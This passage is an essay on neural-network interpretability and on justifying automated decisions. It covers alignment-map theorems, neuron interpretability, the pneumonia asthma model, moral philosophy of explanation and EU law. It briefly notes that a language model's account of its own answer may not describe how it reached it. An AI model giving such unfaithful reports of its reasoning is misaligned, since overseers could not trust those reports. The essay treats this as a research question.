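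The proof shows only that a suitable map exists, so the researchers also tried to find some by training. In one experiment, a small network received four groups of numbers. It had to decide whether the first two groups were equal, whether the last two were equal, and whether those answers agreed. With linear maps, which use only weighted sums of the units' activity, an algorithm following these steps fitted the network's third layer much worse than its earlier ones. With more flexible maps, the algorithm fitted every layer almost perfectly, so the poor linear fit doesn't show that the third layer had lost the two separate answers. But the flexible maps also matched over 80 per cent of swaps in an untrained network.

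In a second experiment, language models had to complete sentences about two people, such as Anna and Tom, with the right name. The algorithm first works out the order in which the names appear, then uses it to choose one. The models had between 31 million and 410 million parameters, and only the larger ones learned the task. With flexible maps, Sutter and colleagues matched the algorithm perfectly to untrained models of every size. An untrained model has no method for choosing the right name, so the map must have supplied one.

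Testing a map on new cases can expose some of these empty matches. When the test sentences used names that had not appeared in the maps' training data, the maps matched few of the swaps, which suggests that they had partly memorised the names. But in other experiments the maps did work on unseen examples, so this check would not catch every mistake. The researchers also could not fit every algorithm in practice. One that only stored the first group of numbers stayed at about 50 per cent with every kind of map, perhaps because even the flexible maps were too small.

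### Findings in random networks

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found places in the salmon's brain whose activity seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs. The researchers had tested many places without correcting for the number of tests, so some passed by chance.

Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, report something similar in a language model called BERT. They gave it random parameters and ran it on 300 sentences from film reviews. Several of the main patterns in its activity correlated with whether a review was positive, and a probe could predict this from the activity better than chance. Some of the correlations might be due to chance. The probe may have succeeded because even a random network passes on information about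 the words it receives, and a word like "awful" often indicates a negative review. The activity would then carry information about whether a review was positive, but finding it there would reveal nothing about what a trained model has learned.

One proposed check is to run the same analysis on a copy of the network with random parameters, and to believe only the findings that go beyond what the copy produces. For probes, this removed some false findings and greatly reduced other effects. Its proponents call it a very low bar, because an explanation can pass it and still fit the network no better than many others.

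To deal with ties, they propose treating an explanation as something that researchers estimate from data, like the effect of a drug. Researchers would first choose a set of questions about the network, a class of permitted explanations and a measure of error. The error of an explanation e is then

L(e) = E[ D(q(C), Sₑ(q)) ],

where C is the network together with the inputs of interest, q(C) is the true answer to question q, Sₑ(q) is the explanation's answer, D measures the difference between the two, and E takes the average over the questions. The problem is identifiable if exactly one explanation has the lowest error.

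Our two invented loan rules fit equally well if the questions cover only people who earn £30,000 or more. A question about someone in group A who earns £20,000 would show which rule fits better. If no available question can separate the explanations, researchers should report all the remaining ones, much as they report a range for a drug's effect after a clinical trial.

### Restricting the map

Most researchers avoid the theorem's consequences by using only linear maps. This rules out our table for XOR, because no weighted sum of the two units equals 1 when exactly one of them is on and 0 otherwise. In the name-completion experiment, linear maps came close to a perfect match only in the fully trained model, and the match improved roughly in step with the model's performance, as we would expect from a test that measures what the model has learned.

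But growing evidence suggests that networks hold some information in non-linear forms, which a linear map would miss. Researchers can't find out how a network holds information with a test that assumes the answer. An earlier debate about how complicated a probe should be ran into the same difficulty and never settled it. Sutter and colleagues lean towards the linear view but say they cannot formally justify it.

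More than one algorithm can also pass when the maps are linear. Suppose the rest of our XOR network subtracts one unit's activity from the other's and ignores the sign. The difference is a weighted sum, and we can read any nonzero difference as "the inputs differ". If we replace the difference in one run with the difference from another, the output changes exactly as the second algorithm predicts. The first algorithm also passes, so a linear test would not show whether the comparison happens at this layer or after it.

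### Stating the claim exactly

Researchers can also avoid conflict between explanations by claiming less. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, want researchers to specify the quantity they are estimating, the interventions they allow, and the set of hypotheses that their evidence cannot tell apart. Their example is a language model that declines harmful requests. If changing some internal activity makes the model decline more often, researchers can claim only that the change has this effect on the prompts they tested. They have not established that this activity is the model's only mechanism for declining, or that changing it will work against new attempts to trick the model.

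Other claims concern a single case, such as what change would have made the model decline a request it fulfilled. Joshi and colleagues say that researchers mostly can't verify such claims. That seems too pessimistic when the claim specifies a change to the network's activity, because researchers can usually rerun the same prompt with that change. It is much harder to show that the change altered only the concept they intended.

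Which explanations researchers can tell apart depends on the tests they can run. Joshi and colleagues compare this to two iron filings, one magnetised and one not. Nobody could tell them apart by looking at or weighing them, but a magnet would separate them. Similarly, if the tone and topic of a set of texts always change together, no analysis of those texts can show which of the two a feature represents.

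This advice would prevent many overstatements. In the XOR example, both sides could agree on what happens when we swap a given pair of activities. But the engineer may want to know where the comparison takes place, and a carefully limited claim leaves that question open.

### Counting equivalent explanations once

Some explanations that seem to compete may be the same explanation in different words. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* counts two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. The paper also gives a test for whether two networks share an interpretation, without first working out what it is. Researchers make variants of each network by altering parts that don't affect its behaviour. If the first network's activity is about as similar to the second's as it is to its own variants', the two networks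 get a score near 1.

The paper tested this on networks that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. It used 100 networks for each of six known methods, four based on sorting the list and two on counting. Pairs of networks with the same method scored high. Pairs that sorted in different ways averaged 0.43, and pairs of one sorting and one counting network averaged 0.01. On the name-completion task, models from the GPT-2 and Pythia families averaged 0.13 with each other, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within the families. This agrees with earlier work that found different circuits in the two families.

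If a small model shares an interpretation with a large one, researchers could study the small one instead. They would still have to find the interpretation, since a high score doesn't identify it. The definition of equivalence also depends on what counts as implementing an algorithm. By the theorem of Sutter and colleagues, if we allowed any alignment map, nearly every network that performs a task would implement every algorithm for it, and all those algorithms would count as the same.

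### Simplicity and unification

Scientists often have several theories that fit their data, and they tend to prefer those that are simple or explain many things at once. Kola Ayonrinde and Louis Jaburi argued in 2025 that researchers should judge explanations of networks by virtues like these.

Simplicity helps with the XOR table if we count the map as part of the explanation. The second algorithm is very short, but its map must include the comparison, while the first needs only the map "read each unit as it is". Unification favours the trigonometric account of modular addition over a separate list of frequencies for each network, because one argument explains why all the networks work.

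But these virtues may not narrow the explanations to one. Méloux and colleagues found that preferring small circuits still left more than one in their experiments, and they doubt that one extra unit is a good reason to reject a completely different explanation. A network also may not use the simplest method that fits. Training rewards accurate predictions, and the bank's program could have reached the same decisions by a roundabout method. A simple explanation is worth trying first because it is easier to understand and use, but its simplicity is weak evidence that it describes this network.

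### Several descriptions for several purposes

Perhaps we should not expect a single explanation. Williams and colleagues, who argued that mechanistic interpretability needs philosophy, think there may be several good ways to divide a network into parts, depending on what researchers want to explain. A cardiologist and a biochemist divide the heart differently, and neither is wrong. Classical mechanics has two standard formulations, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, which describe systems in different terms but predict the same motions.

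This accounts for many differences between explanations, but not for all the conflicts that Méloux and colleagues found. They kept the purpose fixed and looked for different explanations of the same behaviour at the same level of detail. Someone who only wants to predict the output of our XOR network can use either algorithm. But an engineer who wants to remove the comparison without damaging the stored inputs needs to know where it happens, and one of the algorithms places it in the wrong layer.

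### Features or neurons

Researchers now actively disagree about the choice of parts. Many gave up on single neurons because these often seemed to respond to unrelated things. One neuron in the image-recognition network InceptionV1, for instance, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons uses the same neurons for unrelated concepts. Researchers therefore trained a second model, often a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite the network's activity as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary.

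The features depend partly on the size of that dictionary. When researchers train a larger one on the same network, a feature often splits into several narrower ones. For example, a feature for legal language might become separate features for contracts and court judgments. Both dictionaries could describe the activity well, and nothing in the network determines how finely to divide it.

Neurons avoid this problem because they are part of the network itself. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons gave descriptions as sparse as those from sparse autoencoders. Researchers had preferred features partly because explanations based on neurons seemed to need too many neurons.

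Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* went much further in October 2026. Cammarata had helped establish the idea of superposition, but now argues that he and others misread the evidence for it. He now thinks the cat and car neuron detects V shapes. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, it also responds to pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. Cammarata blames much of the remaining confusion on poor tools and network designs. With changes to InceptionV1's design, but not to its size or training data, he could easily interpret at least 99 per cent of the neurons in its last layer, where he had previously understood almost none.

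For the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata counted each neuron's positive and negative activity separately. He estimates that about 90 per cent of these halves have one main job and another 7 per cent have two related jobs. He does not yet understand 2 to 4 per cent. In 2023, he had interpreted only 1.7 per cent of the neurons in an older model, GPT-2 XL, but the blogger thezvi warns in *I Can See Everything* that the 1.7 and 90 per cent figures are not comparable. A fairer comparison is with Cammarata's new estimate for GPT-2 XL, about 70 per cent in a sample of 500 neurons, though he may also have used a different standard.

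Whether a neuron does one job or several depends on what counts as one job. Cammarata describes a neuron that at first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". He thinks neurons often branch out this way during training. The history explains why one neuron responds to all three, but someone who knew only that it detected "iy" would never predict that it would come to detect "do it yourself". IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reports that Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the essay defines a single meaning too loosely.

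*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, 2026) examines both what activates a neuron and what the neuron adds to the model's output. One neuron in a Llama model promotes the word "John" in two seemingly unrelated kinds of text. In text about password cracking, the word is for the program John the Ripper, and in text about the Gospels, it is for the author of the fourth Gospel. In the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less. Changing a fact usually meant changing many neurons, but these generally represented concepts related to the fact.

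Neurons and trained methods may suit different jobs. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that steering a model's behaviour through its neurons works about as well as using trained methods, but that neurons are usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

Even if every neuron had a clear meaning, an explanation might need a great many of them. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, switched off all but the most active neurons on each token. In one model, which selects certain sections to run on each token, keeping about 8 per cent of the neurons in those sections raised the loss by only 2.9 per cent. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, limited 23 models in the same way. In the Gemma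 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest, but the number needed for each token rose about twentyfold.

Nanda also worries that a harmless-looking neuron could contribute to something dangerous when it is active together with another. Sutter and colleagues found some support for the idea that combinations matter. When they matched each variable in an algorithm to its own set of neurons, with no other conversion, the fit was generally worse than with any other kind of map. In the bank's program, one unit could output the income plus the bonus and another the income minus the bonus. Each is easy to describe, but an engineer looking for a unit that represents the bonus would not find one.

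## Whether the facts behind an output justify it

In the mid-1990s, researchers trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. One model consisted of readable rules, one of which was that patients with asthma have a lower risk of dying. This rule described a real pattern, even though asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou et al., 2015) explains that hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other patients.

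Suppose that 5 in every 100 of these asthma patients die in intensive care, but 20 would die at home. Among other patients, 10 in every 100 die with the treatment they usually get. A model trained on the hospital's records will correctly learn that the asthma patients are half as likely to die. If the hospital sends them home because of their low risk, four times as many will die. The hospital needed to know how likely patients would be to die at home, but the model learned how likely they are to die with their usual care.

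Asthma affected the model's predictions and was good evidence of what had happened to past patients, but it did not justify treating new patients with asthma as low risk. *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (Caruana, 2022) notes that a model with this pattern suits health insurers but needs repair before doctors use it to choose treatments. An insurer wants to predict what will happen to patients who receive the usual care, so the same prediction can justify one decision and not another.

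Neural networks were the most accurate models in the original project. On one set of records, a network had an 86 per cent chance of giving a patient who died a higher risk than a patient who survived, compared with 77 per cent for logistic regression, a simpler method that adds up a weighted score for each input. The researchers nevertheless chose logistic regression. They assumed that the networks had learned the asthma pattern too, and they knew several ways to correct it, but they worried that the networks might have learned similar patterns that nobody had noticed. For example, if pregnant women with pneumonia also received especially intensive treatment, a network might recommend sending them home.

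Twenty years later, Caruana and colleagues trained a more accurate readable model on the records of 14,199 patients from the same project. It gives each patient a separate risk score for each input and for a few pairs of inputs, then adds the scores and a baseline to get a total, S. The predicted probability of death is 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). A total of −2.2 means a risk of about 10 per cent, and one more point raises it to about 23 per cent. Because the scores are separate, doctors can look at a graph of each one and change the scores it shows.

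This model also gave negative scores to asthma, chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. Caruana and colleagues suspect that patients with the last two also received earlier or more intensive care, but say that someone would need to investigate. The model also predicted a lower risk for patients whose blood urea nobody had measured, probably because doctors don't order the test for people who look healthy. If a hospital relied on the model instead of a doctor's impression, a missing test might no longer be a sign of health.

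Doctors can remove the asthma score or make it positive. Removing it would still underestimate the danger of sending these patients home, because the model would treat asthma as irrelevant. Doctors can't work out the right score from the records, since so few of these patients went without intensive care, and would have to rely on other medical knowledge. An explanation of the model can therefore show that one of its reasons is bad without providing a good one to replace it.

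### The normative relevance argument

Once the researchers knew why asthma predicted survival, they could see that it was no reason to send a patient home. They all agreed that hospital beds should go to the patients who would be in most danger without them. The bank and our applicant may not have a similar agreement about who should get a loan. Suppose the bank shows that people in group B default more often, and explains exactly why. The applicant could accept all of this and still deny that a lender should hold it against them.

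Philosophers call facts about what is right, wrong or good, or about what someone ought to do, normative facts. A familiar argument, which Väyrynen sets out step by step, concludes that such facts never have a full explanation in other terms. It applies to the bank's reply as well as to Väyrynen's example, an act that is wrong because it is stealing:

1. Suppose that some non-normative facts explain a normative fact. For example, the fact that an act involves stealing explains why it is wrong.
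2. They can explain it only if, and because, they have the right kind of normative relevance. Stealing has to count against an act.
3. It is itself a normative fact that they have this relevance.
4. They cannot explain their own relevance. The fact that the act involves stealing does not explain why stealing counts against it.
5. The explanation is therefore incomplete, and completing it requires a further normative fact, perhaps that stealing makes acts wrong.
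6. The example was arbitrary, so no normative fact has a complete explanation that leaves out all other normative facts.

The argument seems to start a regress. If we need a further normative fact to explain why the act is wrong, we will need another to explain that one, and so on. But Väyrynen points out a gap in this reasoning. It may be that stealing explains the wrongness only if stealing is relevant, without its relevance being part of the explanation. We would then have explained why the act is wrong, and why stealing is relevant would be a separate question. Skow similarly separates the reasons why something happened from the reasons why those are reasons.

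Väyrynen thinks the argument retains some force without the regress. If someone lists many non-normative facts and concludes that you ought to do something, you could understand all of them and still sensibly ask why you ought to do it. Repeating the list would not answer your question, and adding more facts of the same kind might not either. Saying that one of the facts is a reason for doing it would at least begin to answer it.

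Some philosophers would reject the fourth step. If being right simply is maximising happiness, then nothing about an act's rightness is left to explain once we know that it maximises happiness. Väyrynen does not rule this out but says that anyone who holds such a view has to show how the happiness justifies the act. Other philosophers accept the argument and conclude that some normative facts have no explanation. They must then explain why those facts are exempt.

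### What counts, and what makes it count

Väyrynen also distinguishes the bearers of normativity from its sources. The pain of touching a hot stove is a reason not to touch it, so the pain is a bearer. A source is whatever makes the pain a reason. A follower of Kant might say that a general moral law explains why certain facts are reasons but is not itself another reason. Similarly, someone might hold that lying is wrong because nobody could reasonably accept principles that permitted it, but deny that this fact about principles is one of the features that make a lie wrong.

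In the loan case, one fact that might justify a refusal is that the applicant could not afford the repayments. If the bank cites this fact, the applicant may agree that it counts against the loan, and the bank need not justify it further. If the bank cites the postcode, the applicant is likely to ask why that should count. The bank might answer that lenders may use any accurate predictor of default, or that its savers would otherwise bear the losses. The applicant might reply that nobody should pay for their neighbours' defaults. A fuller account of how the program uses postcodes would not settle this disagreement.

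The difference also lets us tell whether the bank has even tried to justify the refusal. In *Normative Explanation and Justification*, Väyrynen proposes that a complete and correct explanation of a normative fact must identify features that go at least some way towards justifying a response. If helping a homeless shelter is good, the facts that make it good should give people some reason to support or commend it. Scientific explanations don't have to do this. For example, explaining why water boils at 100°C at sea level doesn't justify any particular response to the boiling. By Väyrynen's standard, if the bank cites only its old records, it has not begun to justify the refusal.

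### Berker's case against principles

Many philosophers think that the missing normative fact is a general principle. Berker argues in *The Explanatory Ambitions of Moral Principles* that principles do not help explain why a particular act is wrong. Suppose Ann breaks a promise, and breaking a promise makes an act wrong unless something outweighs it. On the view Berker rejects, Ann's act is wrong because of both the broken promise and the principle about promises.

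Berker considers two readings of the principle. If it means that breaking a promise is enough to make an act wrong, then the broken promise explains the wrongness by itself and the principle is redundant. If it means only that every possible act of promise-breaking is wrong, it doesn't seem able to explain anything. Similarly, all red and round things are necessarily red, but nobody would explain why a ball is red by saying that it is red and round and that all such things are red.

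A defender could rewrite the principle to include itself among the things that make promise-breaking wrong. Berker finds this circular, because nothing independent of the principle would settle whether it helps make promise-breaking wrong. Berker also does not accept that the principle explains why the broken promise makes Ann's act wrong. A general truth does not usually explain its own instances, and the instances may instead explain the general truth. For Berker, particular broken promises make particular acts wrong, and the principle states what such cases have in common.

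This is a serious objection to the idea that every complete justification must contain a principle. It is a weaker objection to the normative relevance argument, because the further normative fact need not be general. Berker is inclined to think it is itself a normative fact that Ann's act is wrong because she broke a promise, and allows that some facts about reasons may have no explanation, such as the fact that the experience of agony is a reason to avoid future agony.

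If Berker is right, the applicant's inability to afford the repayments could completely explain why the bank should refuse, without an added principle about lending. But someone who doubts that the inability counts against the loan still could not find the answer in the program's parameters. The bank may also need principles as guides for deciding what to do, a use Berker sets aside to discuss them as accounts of what makes acts right or wrong. A lender with thousands of applicants needs some guide to which facts it may use.

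### Three questions about one output

People who ask for the reasons behind an output may be asking any of these questions:

- Which facts moved the model?
- Which facts, if any, justify the output?
- Did the model rely on the facts that moved it because they justify the output?

The answers can come apart, as the cases in this table show. Each row concerns the fact in its first column.

| Fact | Did it move the model? | Does it justify the output? | Did the model rely on it because it does? |
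|---|---|---|---|
| A patient has asthma, and the model predicts a low risk at home | Yes | No | No |
| An applicant forged their documents, but the program refused them because of their postcode | No | Yes | No |
| An applicant can't afford the repayments on £30,000 a year, and the program refuses every income that low | Yes | Yes | No |
| A program works out that an applicant can't afford the repayments, and refuses for that reason | Yes | Yes | Yes |

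The third row is the easiest to overlook. The program's output is right and it relied on the right fact, but it relied on that fact only because low incomes happened to go with defaults in the old records. It would have used star signs in the same way if they had predicted default equally well.

Nautilus' *Is Artificial Intelligence Permanently Inscrutable?* describes a network with a related fault. When researchers asked it whether the windows in a picture had drapes, it first looked at the bottom of the image and stopped if it found a bed. Bedroom windows in its training pictures may often have had drapes, so the network could answer correctly without looking at a window. It would probably be wrong about a bedroom with bare windows.

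Philosophers make the same distinction about people. Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, consider someone who could buy a plane ticket or give the money to Doctors Without Borders. Someone who donates because people are dying responds well to the situation, while someone who donates to look good, or because most doctors have brown eyes, does the same thing without responding well. The first person would presumably still donate if the doctors' eyes were blue.

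For a model to rely on a fact because it justifies the output, the fact must both influence the model and justify the output. But a program can be sensitive to the right kind of fact and still produce an unjustified decision. Suppose someone earns £50,000, but the program in the last row of the table reads a mistyped income of £30,000 and refuses them. The refusal is wrong even though the program's method is as good as before.

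### What interpretability can reveal

Interpretability methods are best suited to finding out which facts influenced a model's output, but no such method can establish by itself that those facts justify it. In the asthma case, someone also had to know how hospitals treat asthma patients and what the prediction was for. Studying the network could not have shown that patients belong in intensive care when they would otherwise be in danger.

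Researchers can partly test whether a model relies on a fact because it justifies the output. They need cases in which the fact stays the same but no longer justifies that output. An income of £30,000 may justify refusing a loan of £50,000 but not one of £500. The bank's points rule uses only income and postcode, so it would refuse our applicant either loan, regardless of whether they could afford the repayments. If a more complicated program changed its answer with the size of the loan, the engineer could look inside it for a step that compares income with repayments, and patch that step to check its role.

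Such tests still require people to decide which changes ought to matter. They also miss one way justification can explain what a model does. The bank's designers might have included income because they thought lenders should consider what borrowers can afford, and left out religion because they thought lenders should ignore it. The program would then use income partly because of a judgement about what counts as a good reason, although its parameters don't record that judgement. The engineer would have to ask the designers or read their notes to find it.

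A language model's explanation of its own answer, like the one Claude 3.5 Haiku gave for its sum, may justify the answer without describing how the model produced it. The explanation can help readers check whether the answer is right, but they need evidence about the model's method to judge whether to trust its next answer.

### Rules that people can state but not defend

In *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (2018), Andrew Selbst and Solon Barocas separate two complaints that people often confuse. A model is inscrutable if nobody can give a sensible description of its rules. It is nonintuitive if people can read the rules but can't see why they make sense. The asthma rule was nonintuitive, because it took only a few words to state but still baffled people.

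Selbst and Barocas argue that credit laws in the United States, data protection law in the EU and most technical methods deal almost entirely with inscrutability. Once a rule is written down, people tend to judge it by whether they can think of a plausible reason for it. This works badly for machine learning, which is valuable partly because it finds relationships that nobody would have guessed. People may reject a sound rule because it seems strange, or accept one that reflects past unfairness because it seems familiar.

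The pneumonia model contains examples of both difficulties. Its predicted risk rises with age, as expected, but with small jumps at 67 and 86. Caruana and colleagues suggest that the first may be related to retirement, which could change people's activity or health insurance. The second is harder to explain. Doctors may treat patients over 85 differently, in ways that raise their risk, or the jump may be an error in the model. If worse treatment were the cause, a reader who accepted "older patients are at higher risk" as common sense would miss it. The researchers could raise these questions only because they had a readable graph, and they would need other evidence to determine what caused the jumps.

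Selbst and Barocas therefore want institutions to explain how they developed a model as well as how it works. For the bank, this would mean recording why it chose to predict default, where its repayment records came from, which inputs it considered and rejected, and what it did about differences between groups A and B. This record would help a regulator decide whether the bank's choices were defensible. The regulator would still have to evaluate the bank's reasons, since all of them could be bad.

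People can also trust readable rules too easily. Nautilus reports that the IBM researcher Dmitry Malioutov offered an insurance company an accurate neural network and a less accurate model made of rules. The company chose the rules, which Malioutov said its staff could relate to more. Being able to relate to a rule is not evidence that it treats customers properly, though the company may have had good reason for its choice, since its staff could check the rules against what they knew.

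### Reasons for the person who decides

A bank official who has to approve each refusal may need more than a record of how the program was developed. In *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Kevin Baum and colleagues argue that someone can properly take responsibility for a decision based on a program's advice only if they have a suitable explanation of that advice. They think explanations that give reasons are especially useful when the person and the program disagree.

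Suppose the official would approve our applicant and the program recommends refusal. If the official learns only that the program is right 90 per cent of the time, they can follow or ignore the recommendation, but they can't tell whether it is based on something they missed. If they learn that the program calculated that the income was too low for the repayments, they can check the calculation. If they learn that it relied on the postcode, they may decide that the bank should disregard it.

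*Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009), by the philosopher Alison Hills, helps to explain why this matters. Hills was writing about morality when she first described the six abilities involved in understanding why something is so. In one example, Eleanor believes that eating meat is wrong because a trustworthy friend has told her so. Hills allows that Eleanor may know that it is wrong, but Eleanor doesn't understand why, so she can't work out what follows for a slightly different case or defend her view to somebody else. For Hills, moral understanding matters because people who have it can act for the right reasons and justify themselves to others.

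An official who refuses loans because a reliable program recommends it is in Eleanor's position. Every refusal might be justified, and the official might even know that, but they still could not give the applicant a reason or notice when an unusual case called for a different decision. Learning the program's circuits would not give them moral understanding either, unless they could also see why the facts it used should count.

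Some reinforcement learning systems, which learn by trial and error to obtain a numerical reward, would be of little help to the official. Knoks and Slavkovik point out that if such a system is trained only through feedback on its behaviour, the only justification available for its action is that it maximised the reward. This describes what training favoured but doesn't show whether the people who set the reward chose well. They also observe that someone who serves a vegan lunch can satisfy their guests by saying it seemed right, but that people would expect more from a machine.

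John Zerilli questions whether machines should have to meet a much higher standard than people. We ask judges and doctors for their reasons, not for an account of their neurons. In *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions* (2022), he defends explanations that people can follow, even when they leave out most of a network's computation.

That seems right about the level of detail, but the explanation still has to identify what led to the model's output. If the program refused our applicant because of their postcode, and a second program then wrote a sensible paragraph about affordability, the official would have a reason for the refusal but wouldn't know what led the program to refuse. The refusal might be correct, but the official would be unprepared for the program's decision on the next applicant, who has a high income and lives in group B. People also sometimes give reasons that did not influence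 their decisions, but this is a fault in human explanations and hardly a reason to accept it from machines.

### Judging systems by their results

Others think this puts too much weight on explanations. The philosopher Alex John London argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) that when knowledge of causes is incomplete, as it often is in medicine, explaining a result can matter less than being able to produce it and check it. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and the evidence that it did justified prescribing it. On this view, hospitals should carefully test whether a model works for a particular purpose, and should not reject the most accurate model just because nobody can explain it.

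The pneumonia project shows that such a rejection can lead to worse predictions, which can also harm patients. On one set of records, the readable methods of the 1990s ranked patients noticeably less well than the networks. The gap has since narrowed. On the records that Caruana and colleagues used in 2015, the networks had beaten logistic regression by about two percentage points, and the newer readable model made up most of that difference.

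The same project shows how easily people can test for the wrong result. The networks were accurate on patients whose records the researchers had held back from training, but those patients, like the ones in the training data, had received the usual care. To find the asthma problem through results alone, a hospital would have had to follow the model's advice and count the deaths. Caruana and colleagues note that it is usually unethical to change or randomise patients' care just to collect better data. Reading the rules exposed the danger before anyone was hurt. London's proposal can accommodate this, because testing the model for the right purpose would mean testing what happens when doctors use it. But when that test is dangerous, an explanation may be the safest source of evidence about what it would show.

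We also can't use results to decide which results matter. Doctors and patients mostly agree that a pneumonia model should save lives, so a successful trial could justify using one that nobody understands. But even if a trial proved that using postcodes reduces the bank's losses, our applicant could still object that the bank had divided the benefits and burdens unfairly. The bank could try to measure unfairness too, but it would first have to decide what is unfair. The case for judging a model by its results is therefore much stronger for the hospital than for the bank.

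### The legal right to an explanation

EU law gives people some right to an explanation, and the EU's highest court recently clarified what companies must provide. In that case, an Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) allows people subject to such decisions to request "meaningful information about the logic involved".

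In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the EU recounts that the agency told the customer it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting" in her score. An Austrian court found this explanation inadequate in 2019. The explanation resembles an attribution report that gives our applicant's income and postcode −0.5 each. Nobody could work out from that report how the program combined them.

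A court in Vienna then had to decide what information the agency had to give her, and appointed an expert. The expert said she needed at least the data the agency had used, the mathematical formula, the value it gave her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. To let her check this information, the expert also wanted the agency to list the scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers. The Vienna court asked the EU court for guidance.

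The Court of Justice of the EU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release on the judgment of 27 February 2025, says that a company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. Handing over an algorithm is not enough, because that is neither concise nor intelligible. It may be appropriate to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result, the kind of explanation Wachter and colleagues proposed in 2017.

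The court also ruled that a company that thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the interests on both sides. Austria had a law that generally denied people access whenever it would compromise a trade secret, and the court ruled that the GDPR does not allow this.

These requirements mainly concern the facts that affected the assessment and how the company used them. The "principles" in the judgment are the ones the company applied, whether or not they are good. If the bank operated in the EU, it could probably comply by explaining the points rule in plain words and adding that an income of £45,000 would have secured the loan. It would not have to show that a postcode should count for 15 points. The word "actually" rules out a persuasive justification that played no part in the decision, since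 it would not describe what the company applied.

The explanation is nevertheless supposed to help people challenge decisions, and other parts of the law provide some of the grounds for doing so. The GDPR generally forbids companies to base fully automated decisions of this kind on especially sensitive data, such as data about health, religion or ethnic origin, even if the data predict well. An applicant who learns that the bank used such data therefore has a strong objection, because legislators have already decided against its use. If the bank used the applicant's postcode instead, the applicant may have to argue that the postcode is a proxy for something the law protects, or that lenders ought not to use it even if they legally may.

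The rules may soon change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR in a package called the Digital Omnibus. Domínguez de Olazábal, of the campaign group European Digital Rights, argues in *The Digital Omnibus and EU data governance* (2026) that the proposal would weaken the limits on automated decisions, because a company could claim that its service's design made automation necessary even if a person could have made the decision.

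The Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, agreed its position on 21 October 2026. According to Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026), the position would make it easier for organisations to treat some requests for personal data as excessive, such as when someone sends many similar requests purely to cause harm. These two changes would affect when companies may automate a decision and when they may refuse a request, but would not directly alter what an explanation has to contain. White reported the next day, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, that the Council was about to negotiate with the other EU institutions, so the amendments were still proposals.

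## Testing understanding by prediction, control and teaching

A bank can give an explanation that satisfies a court and still not know whether the applicant understands it. The bank can find out by testing what the applicant can now do. Someone who understands the points rule should be able to predict the program's decisions about other people, say what would change those decisions, and teach the rule to somebody else. Hills's list of abilities covers much of this.

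Someone can pass one of these tests without understanding the subject, or fail one despite understanding it. A sailor can predict high tide from a printed table without knowing that the moon affects the tides, and astronomers understand eclipses although they can't cause one.

### Predicting the output

Simulatability is the ability to predict a model's outputs from its explanations. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) describes two ways to test it. In forward simulation, a person sees an input and an explanation and predicts the output. In counterfactual simulation, the person sees an input, its output and an explanation, then predicts the model's output for an altered input.

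Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, tested forward simulation with 200 people. Each participant saw wavy lines and predicted whether an AI would label each one A or B. Every A line contained an added peak and every B line an added valley, among random peaks and valleys of similar size. A heatmap showed which part of the line determined the label, but participants had to work out what to look for there. The researchers invented the rule and used no real AI, so they knew exactly how accurate each heatmap was. For three of the four groups, they shifted the highlighted region so it only partly covered the right section.

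Participants practised on 20 lines with feedback, then predicted the labels of 20 more without it. Guessing would be about 50 per cent accurate.

| Overlap between the highlighted region and the right section | Average accuracy | People who could state the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Even with perfect heatmaps, only 23 of 51 people got at least 16 predictions right, and many of the others did no better than chance. In the two groups with the worst heatmaps, nobody got more than 15 right. Yet about 40 per cent of those groups agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 59 per cent of those with perfect heatmaps.

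Of the 23 good predictors, 12 correctly described the rule, 9 described a different one and 2 reported no pattern. The other 11 may have learned the rule without being able to describe it, or they may have found another cue that usually gave the same answer. Hills would expect someone who understands to be able to explain as well as predict, and a prediction score doesn't measure the ability to explain. Every participant had a heatmap, so the study compares accurate explanations with inaccurate ones but doesn't test whether either is better than none.

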